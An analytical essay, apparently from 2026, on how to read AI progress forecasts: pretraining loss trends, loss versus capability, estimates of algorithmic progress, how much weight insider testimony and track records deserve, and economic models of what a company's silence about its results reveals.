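Each company measured loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at the other. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) says that readers can compare only the slopes. But the slopes also depend on the sample. If half of one company's sample consists of tokens that every model predicts perfectly, the same improvement will produce only half the slope. Comparing each company's recent slope with its own earlier one is safer.

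### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One explanation is that research itself has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. A more mundane one is that OpenAI had fallen behind on scaling and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls the second explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and complains that METR left it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which would fit news leaks from 2024. After solving its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power it had acquired in the meantime.

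The estimated timing allows for another large training run after OpenAI's model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months.

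OpenAI's own numbers give this explanation some support. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, so part of the fall in 2026 only returned the company to a loss it had already reached. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. If the latest released model has a loss of, say, 0.78, the average fall between the two is about 0.056 a year, roughly a third of METR's later slope. A defender of the faster-research explanation could reply that GPT-4.5 was unusually large and expensive, so matching it with a cheaper model would be real progress. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power each model used to judge that reply.

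Anthropic has provided a little evidence about this. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so several years of progress at Anthropic may have needed less than five times as much computing power as GPT-4. If so, much of that progress must have come from better data and methods. But McCandlish's statement doesn't show that data and methods improved faster in 2026 than before, or that OpenAI's models improved in the same way.

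A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, and OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose a model's losses on a piece of code total 900 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the code as a whole equally well, the average rises to about 0.95. The change could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early part of the curve too flat. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

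The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape, because every model was tested on the same code, and an unusually easy or hard sample would have affected them all. The choice of code is a more serious worry. If AI models helped to write it, later models trained on similar code might predict its style easily without being better at anything else. Later training data might also have included code copied from the sample. The fall in Anthropic's loss seems to have sped up on a different company's code, which makes a pure artefact less likely, though the speed-up there is weaker.

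METR's post discusses what further data would help. Each of these explanations also suggests something that OpenAI could publish:

- Raschka wants the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Under the catch-up explanation, much of the sudden fall should disappear from such a chart.
- Loss per byte of text, instead of per token, would remove the effect of the tokenizer.
- Scores on a second sample, preferably one that an outsider chose after training ended, would test whether the original sample was unusual.
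- Small models trained with each year's recipe would show how much the methods had improved at a fixed amount of computation.

Later measurements will also help to distinguish the explanations. If the latest model is at 0.78 and the recent rate continues, OpenAI's loss should be about 0.62 a year later. At the rate before 2026, it would be 0.76. If the catch-up explanation is right, the fall will slow once the accumulated computing power and research are used up. The recent trend can't continue for long in any case, because the loss would reach zero within about five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

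### From loss to abilities

To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever makes the text predictable. It can guess the next word of a fixed phrase from memory, but doing a calculation helps it predict the calculation's last line. Pachocki describes training as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. On this view, much of what people call intelligence comes from learning to compress a very large amount of data.

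Experiments give this idea some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on later tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics, models began to do better than guessing only once their loss fell below a certain level.

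The loss at which a model gains a particular ability is usually known only afterwards. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could predict the loss of next year's model to two decimal places and still not know whether it will be able to design a drug.

A large gain in reasoning can barely change a model's loss, partly because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires hard reasoning, and that a new model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045. A slight improvement in predicting spaces and brackets could lower the average by the same amount.

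To show how much pretraining loss misses, Kaplan sets OpenAI's published losses beside capability scores from an internal Anthropic index, which combines many tests into one number. oaoage lists the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining helped. But reinforcement learning gave o1 and o3 larger gains with almost no change in loss. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, and their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Someone watching only the loss in 2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, when OpenAI was actually making one of its largest advances.

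The opposite happened in 2026. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but that neither METR's capability index nor the similar Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a break at that time. In a short note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and the strength of pretraining has varied over time in OpenAI's models. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that predicting future ability from the loss curve also requires a separate forecast of how well models will use their extra tokens.

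Breaks in capability trends are easy to misread. The best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025 and then took the lead. The two speed-ups therefore happened at different companies rather than across the whole industry.

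Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write its code, so they expect more acceleration as agents improve. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A one-time change like that may have permanently raised the speed, but it gives no reason to expect another doubling. Both explanations fit the past scores, but they imply very different forecasts for 2028.

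The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration gives some support to the second account. That measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. A general increase in intelligence should have shown up on WeirdML too.

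If companies agree to limit pretraining loss, as Pachocki has proposed, loss may also become a less informative measure of ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, explains Kaplan's objection that a developer could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. The limit would give developers a reason to do this, so the past relationship between loss and ability would be a poor guide.

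### From abilities to effects

The step from abilities to effects in the world has the least evidence to support it. Forecasters often express ability as a task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

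Part of this gap must come from differences in measurement. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to mark the answer, while a company's own research tasks depend on background knowledge and on what colleagues want. Converting a general capability score into a task length also adds error to the estimates. And the companies chose the internal tasks, so outsiders can't tell how typical those tasks are.

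If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the effects. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would handle tasks of any given length in real work about five doubling periods after it did so on benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference in speed lasts, benchmark trends will become steadily worse predictors of what AI does at work.

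Even when a model completes long tasks inside an AI company, that success doesn't translate directly into effects elsewhere. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to connect it to patient records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and a lower loss speeds up neither step. The loss curve may therefore be a very poor guide to next year's economy, even if it is an excellent guide to OpenAI's next model.

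### How much better methods contribute

Forecasts that depend on better algorithms need an estimate of how fast algorithms have been improving. Researchers usually make this estimate after the fact, by working out how much of the improvement computing power doesn't explain. They add a factor k to the scaling law:

L = L∞ + a(kC)^(−b)

If k is 10, a model trained with new methods does as well as one trained with the old methods and ten times the computing power. In the earlier example, a model needed 10^23 operations to reach a loss of 0.93. If another model reaches 0.93 with 10^22 operations two years later, k is 10, and methods have improved about 3.2-fold a year. Economists estimate technical progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that additional workers and machines don't explain. Such an estimate includes everything the researcher didn't measure separately, so k may reflect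 better data, corrected bugs and error as well as new algorithms.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed more to performance than better methods had. Many forecasters treated the eight-month figure as a steady rate that applied to models of any size.

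In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from. By their reckoning, Ho's estimate implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Others they found in the literature added a further factor of less than 10, for a total gain of less than 100 times.

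Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. For example, if a new method were 3 times as efficient at 10^18 operations and its advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in operations, it would be 192 times as efficient at 10^24 operations without any further invention. After allowing for such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

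Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, but a 100-fold gain averages only about 1.5-fold. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments also point to slow progress, with gains of about 1.24-fold a year from better model recipes and 1.5-fold from better data. But they could easily have missed improvements that matter mainly in very large models.

This means algorithmic progress depends more on scaling than many forecasts assume. If companies stopped increasing their computing power, the measured gain from methods would probably slow too, because part of it came from using existing methods at a larger scale. Two forecasters can also honestly report very different rates of progress from the same history if they choose different reference sizes.

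### From steady progress to a method nobody has found

A long record of improvement supports some forecasts that depend on methods nobody has invented yet. If training has become cheaper every year for a decade, it will probably become cheaper next year too, even though nobody can say which new methods will be responsible. The trend is the sum of many small improvements, so it doesn't depend on any single one succeeding.

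A measured trend is less useful when a forecast depends on one particular kind of method. Suppose an investor believes that AI can replace most office workers only if somebody finds a way for models to learn on the job for years, as people do. The record of algorithmic progress shows how much compute developers need to reach a given loss. That amount could fall tenfold again without anyone finding a way for models to learn on the job.

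A base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, can still give a rough answer. If a historian counts two advances as important as the transformer in 11 years, and such advances arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is about 30%. But the advance also has to solve the investor's problem. If one in five would, the chance falls to about 7% over two years and about 30% over ten. The estimate depends as much on the one-in-five figure as on the historical count, and the historian has no way to measure that figure.

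The count is probably biased. Histories of AI describe methods that worked, while most failed projects at companies remain private. Outsiders can list the successes but don't know how many attempts they took or how many other problems remained unsolved after the same amount of effort. But companies now spend far more on research than in 2012, so the old rate may be too low. These errors push in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies has the data to say which is larger.

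A forecast is much easier to test if the developer names the mechanism behind it. Suppose a developer says it will improve its models by running data through the same layers repeatedly, or "looping". It can train looped and ordinary models with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations and compare them. If the looped models are 1.5, 2 and 2.7 times as efficient, the advantage is growing by about a third with each tenfold increase in operations. The developer can then predict an advantage of about 3.6 times at 10^22 operations and test that prediction. Testing at several scales is essential because Gundlach's results suggest that a single small experiment can badly underestimate a method's benefit.

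Pachocki suggests that a burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to the discoveries. This rough mechanism makes the claim more credible than a mere hope that someone will have a new idea. But mathematics, the precedent Pachocki cites, is an unusually favourable case because software can easily check a finished proof. A new training method may need a large and expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works at full scale.

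If AI systems propose 100 times as many methods as human researchers did, but a company can run only five times as many convincing tests, the tests will limit progress unless the systems are also good at choosing which ideas to try. OpenAI would learn more about 2027 from its records of past experiments than from another year of the loss curve. It could check how often methods that won in small experiments kept their advantage in large ones, and whether AI-proposed methods did so more or less often than human ones.

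## When an insider's word should change your mind

OpenAI's records of past experiments would help outsiders judge its expectations for 2027, but outsiders usually have only the word of someone who has seen such records. An insider who says, in effect, "if you could see what I see, you would agree with me" is giving testimony. That may be a reason to think that convincing data exist, but it doesn't provide any of the data.

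### Evidence that evidence exists

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman (2007) illustrates his slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" with two detectives working on the same crime. One has strong evidence against Lefty, the other has equally strong evidence against Righty, and only one suspect can be guilty. Once each detective learns that the other has such evidence, both should stop being confident, even if neither has read the other's file.

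The slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence isn't always true. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, supposes that someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack and that John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and that knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13, because two of the 26 black cards are aces. Learning that the card is black also makes it more likely that John knows it is, say, the two of clubs.

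News that a company has finished a very large training run can raise both the chance that its researchers have seen a great success and the chance that they have seen an expensive disappointment.

Feldman later defended a weaker principle, that anyone with evidence that somebody has evidence for a claim must have some evidence for the claim too. Comesaña and Tal replied in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* that this is true but trivial. Any fact E implies the statement "E or the claim is true", which gives the claim a little support even if E has nothing to do with it. Roche (2014) found a more useful condition in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*. Roughly, the principle holds if the news bears on the claim only through the hidden evidence. The card example fails this condition, because if you already knew that the card wasn't the ace of spades, learning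 that it was black would lower the chance of an ace from 3 in 51 to 1 in 25.

Philosophers still disagree about how to state the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence, and McCutcheon's *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* gives a counterexample to one of the more recent versions. Readers of AI news don't need a general principle if they can estimate how much more likely an insider would be to make a particular statement if it were true than if it were false.

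### What the insider would have said anyway

Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to a company's claim that its unreleased model can do most of its researchers' work. An insider then endorses the claim. The reader thinks the insider would do so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are:

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375

This is a probability of about 27%, so the endorsement has moved the reader by only seven percentage points. Now suppose the insider would endorse a false claim only 10% of the time:

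(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 2.25

The probability is now about 69%, although the insider has said exactly the same thing.

The 0.9 chance that the insider would endorse a true claim hardly matters, since raising it to 1 would move the first result only from 27% to 29%. Incentives matter mainly because they change the chance that the insider would endorse a false claim. That chance is higher for someone who owns shares in the company, is raising money for it, or works among people who all expect success. It may be as high for a sincere enthusiast as for a liar. It is lower for someone who gives a figure and a date that others can soon check, because a mistake would be embarrassing.

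### Tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at their arguments, the views of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice often can't judge the premises of a technical argument but can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that a practised debater may look better informed without being so. Secrecy makes comparing their replies even less useful, since an insider who says "I can't discuss that" may have a decisive answer or none. Credentials don't help much either when the insider and the critic have similar degrees.

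Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. A second expert's agreement should multiply the odds that the first is right by the chance that the second would agree if the first were right, divided by the chance that the second would agree if the first were wrong. A follower who would agree 80% of the time in either case adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

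Suppose five insiders endorse the claim that the reader put at 20%, and each endorsement has the weak likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their judgements are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and the probability rises to 65%. If all five have seen the same internal chart and heard the same presentation, each endorsement after the first might contribute a ratio of only 1.05. The probability then rises to 31%, little more than the 27% justified by one insider.

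Goldman illustrates how interests can affect research with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs. Either way, a reader learns little from one more company-funded study with a favourable or neutral conclusion.

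Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best test of an expert. Most people today can't say whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A novice can therefore check an expert's old predictions without being able to make them. Outsiders can check an insider's old claims about unreleased models in the same way, provided the company eventually releases the models.

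### The case against deference

After reports of disappointing new base models in late 2024, industry leaders who had promised years of progress from bigger models began to say that progress would come from letting models compute for longer before answering. That December, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to these leaders about the future.

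They granted that insiders have private information but thought it put insiders at most a few months ahead, a minor advantage in a three-year forecast. Several companies were close to the state of the art, and some published their models and methods. The leading companies have stayed close together. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the top American companies are zero to two months apart. *AI 2027*, the scenario it grades, had assumed a lead of three to nine months.

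But companies with similar capabilities can all be ahead of what the public has seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump and no lasting acceleration. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend. A lead of a few months can therefore hide a change in the trend, which matters a great deal to a three-year forecast.

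Narayanan and colleagues also denied that insiders had any special skill at forecasting. They argued that universities have plenty of AI experts, that most forecasts only extend a trend, and that the future of a technology depends on business and society as well as engineering. The evidence since then partly supports them. The 421 participants in a public survey about AI in 2025, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted several benchmark scores closely. People can evidently forecast public scores well without private data, though they may well need it to forecast how fast a company's own research is going.

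The point about commercial motives has held up best. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money for it, then stressed its limits when he was running a start-up with far less capital. Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A motive like this pushes a statement's likelihood ratio toward 1, which makes the statement weaker evidence for the claim but not evidence against it. Sceptics have motives too. Yann LeCun was promoting a different approach when he told AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. Goldman notes that whole academic fields may exaggerate their findings to win funding.

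Narayanan and colleagues cited a decade of excessive optimism about self-driving cars as evidence of insiders' poor record, and called for a systematic study of their predictions. They were right to avoid overconfidence in the opposite direction. They warned that it was premature to declare scaling dead, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen much faster than before. They also left open whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real problem, and it has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof with 17 million lines of code.

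Narayanan and colleagues' last argument was about insiders who said "if only you knew what we know". They wrote that when whistleblowers finally came forward, they revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures but based their views on the models' dangers mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

### The case for having listened

In November 2026 METR, which had seen confidential data from Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz was surprised that many people found this surprising. He wrote that people with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim and time was short. He concluded that anyone who changed their mind a lot after reading the report must have made a mistake earlier.

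Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that Anthropic released with the model, estimated at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR's report gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which only just includes Greenblatt's highest figure, so readers who trusted Anthropic's document had the better estimate.

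A reader can change their mind a lot without having made a mistake earlier. Suppose a reader moves from 20% to 27% after hearing an insider who might well have said the same thing if the claim were false. If METR's findings then support the claim with a likelihood ratio of 10, the reader should move to 79%, because the testimony was weak and the new evidence is strong. The earlier estimate was wrong only if the testimony deserved more weight.

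How much insiders' excitement in 2026 should have changed your mind depends partly on what they said when AI was not speeding up work very much. In 2025, as AI Futures Project recalls, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over tasks when allowed to use AI tools. AI Futures Project has since lowered its own estimate of how much AI was helping research in early 2025. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was predicting at the time that AI would soon write nearly all code. If insiders sounded much the same in 2025 as in 2026, listeners could not have told from their excitement which year had the large speed-up. A dated figure in a system card was far more useful for judging that.

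### Warnings of danger

Insiders also warn that their own products could be disastrous. Courts have long given extra credit to statements against the speaker's interest, because people seldom invent things that will hurt them. A warning from an AI company may invite regulation and lawsuits and frighten customers. By that reasoning, the warning deserves more trust than the company's praise for its product.

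Others see such warnings as a kind of advertising. A company that says its model could help someone build a weapon is also telling investors that the model is capable. In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes a suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant and to distract people from harm they are already causing. It adds that one may reasonably doubt whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity.

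Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides some indirect evidence. Many participants in the survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of professional hacking skills, because such scores would attract scrutiny. This was probably one reason the median forecast was 62%, when the best score turned out to be 82%. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Companies were evidently more willing to admit to dangerous abilities than many participants had assumed. That weakens the argument that such admissions are credible because they go against a company's interest, though it doesn't suggest that they were false.

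Many warnings claim both that a company's model is extremely capable and that the company can't reliably control it. The second claim deserves more trust. A company is less likely to make it falsely because, unlike the first, it doesn't help sell the model, although it may help a company that wants a reputation for candour.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker expects to lose something by giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result. Few people would do that for a view they didn't hold. But his refusal doesn't show that he had seen decisive private data, and *AI 2027*, which he later wrote with several others, predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred.

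### Track records

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* gives much lower figures for other large companies, with more than 25% at Google in November 2024 and "maybe 20%, 30%" at Microsoft in April 2025, according to Microsoft's chief executive.

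Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked Amodei's forecast after seven months, charitably reading it as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, and around 90% on a minority of teams. In an interview, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said "on many teams" when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code. An Anthropic employee also gave the 90% figure at a conference, but may only have been repeating Amodei, in which case the remark adds no independent evidence.

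Redwood Research took Amodei's forecast to imply a chance of about 65% that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and 35% that it wouldn't. It estimated that its own forecast would have given the actual outcome, that AI fell short, slightly more than twice the probability his did. This is an advantage of a little over one "bit", which is clear but not enormous. In March 2026, Daring Fireball, which had saved the prediction hoping to mock it, concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new code, though this was an impression rather than a count. If it was right, Amodei's first prediction came true several months late.

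A low estimate was less accurate. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, thought AI could write only 20% to 30% of code, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. But counting lines may make the optimists look more accurate than they were, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers' productivity would less than double.

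Insiders can also be too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025 from insiders, critics and others. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the other, Taylor's own, underestimated it. Gary Marcus made the correct forecast, which was that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

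This wasn't a random sample, and Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. Short deadlines also favour sceptics. Someone who says "not this year" every year will be right until the event happens, but will give no warning of it. LeCun's statement about scaling had no date, so nobody can score it this way.

The survey of 421 forecasters is better evidence because everyone answered the same questions. The table shows some of the results.

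| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the score of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

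Half of the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. We therefore can't use a good record of predicting next year's benchmarks to decide whose view of the next decade to trust.

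Early assessments of a forecast can also mislead. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, Mowshowitz judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was several months ahead of the scenario, which had assumed a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of the year. The two measures of speed-up aren't identical, but a reader who had dismissed the scenario in January would have had to reconsider.

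The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, offers a longer record. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since a forecaster can raise the rate by choosing easier ones.

### What outside experts expected

AAAI's March 2025 report included a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. About 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions about AGI drew a similar share, the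 76% figure, which many people have cited as the verdict of the field, is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 170 people.

The majority could also be right about "current approaches" and still be surprised by what companies achieve with other methods. The respondents may have read the same papers and heard the same arguments, in which case their answers amount to fewer independent judgements than there are respondents. Most of them are academics and probably had no access to the companies' private results.

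In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel of experts that it would survey repeatedly. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI would be a useful assistant but not transformative. A commenter objected that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, so these figures may be unreliable.

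A reader who uses the 23% as a prior should adjust it only for insider testimony that the experts had not already heard. By late 2025 the experts had heard years of confident statements from AI companies and had presumably allowed for them, so counting those statements again would give them too much weight.

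## What companies publish, and what their silence means

AI companies back up their statements with test results, but they choose which results to publish, so readers have to allow for the ones they haven't seen. Economists studied this problem long before language models existed, and their work helps show when a company's silence is a bad sign and when it means very little.

### If publishing were free

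In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a company may be unable to keep the quality of its product secret, even if no law requires disclosure. Suppose the quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and can publish it or say nothing, but it can't lie, perhaps because an auditor would notice. Publishing is free, and the company wants outsiders to rate the product as highly as possible.

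Suppose at first that only companies above 80 publish. Outsiders will assume that a silent company is somewhere between 0 and 80, or 40 on average. A company at 70 would rather they knew the truth, so it publishes too, as does every other company above 40. Outsiders now assume an average of 20 for silent companies, which gives every company above 20 a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

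If unravelling happened in AI, companies would publish all their results, and outsiders could assume the worst about any result a company withheld. Companies don't publish everything, so at least one of the assumptions behind unravelling must be wrong.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia suggested in 1983 that the wrong assumption is that publishing is free. It may help competitors, for example. If publishing costs c, the lowest quality T at which a company publishes satisfies:

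T − c = average quality of companies below T

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is T/2, so T is 2c. If publishing costs 20, only companies above 40 publish, and the silent ones average 20. A company at 60 publishes because it keeps 40 after the cost, more than the 20 outsiders would assume if it stayed silent. A company at 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

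In lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu notes that disclosure may become less harmful to a company over time, which would lower the threshold for disclosing. If a test result would have helped rivals in 2024 but is useless to them now, a company that still withholds it probably has a less respectable reason than protecting itself from competitors.

A common criticism of the model, according to Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that good news costs no more to publish than bad news. In AI the best news may be by far the most expensive, because it shows rivals what to copy. Suppose that publishing costs 20 for results up to 80 but 60 for results above 80. Companies with the very best results then stay silent along with those below T, and T satisfies:

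T − 20 = (T²/2 + 1,800) / (T + 20)

The right-hand side is the average result of all the silent companies, both those below T and those above 80. The solution is about 66, so companies publish only results between 66 and 80. Silent companies average about 46, close to the 50 that outsiders would have assumed anyway. About 23% of silent companies have results above 80, slightly more than the 20% of all companies that do. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which companies also publish only middling results.

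The meaning of a company's silence depends on what it leaves out. A company that omits a benchmark score probably did badly, because publishing a high score attracts customers without giving rivals anything to copy. But a company has good reason to keep quiet about a training method that works, because rivals could copy it.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

In 1985 Ronald Dye changed a different assumption, that outsiders know the company has a result. If some companies have nothing to publish, those with bad results can hide among them. Let p be the chance that a company has no result. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no cost of publishing, the threshold T satisfies:

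T = [50p + (1 − p)T²/200] / [p + (1 − p)T/100]

Outsiders judge a silent company by the average quality of all silent companies, counting those with no result as 50. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has a result, companies publish any result above 41, and outsiders estimate a silent company's quality at 41. If outsiders are 90% sure that a company has a result, that estimate falls to 24.

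Developers routinely run the well-known benchmarks, so a missing score on one of them is suspicious. But outsiders usually don't know which new training methods a company has tried. If the company says nothing about a method, it may have tried the method and failed, succeeded and kept it secret, or never thought of it.

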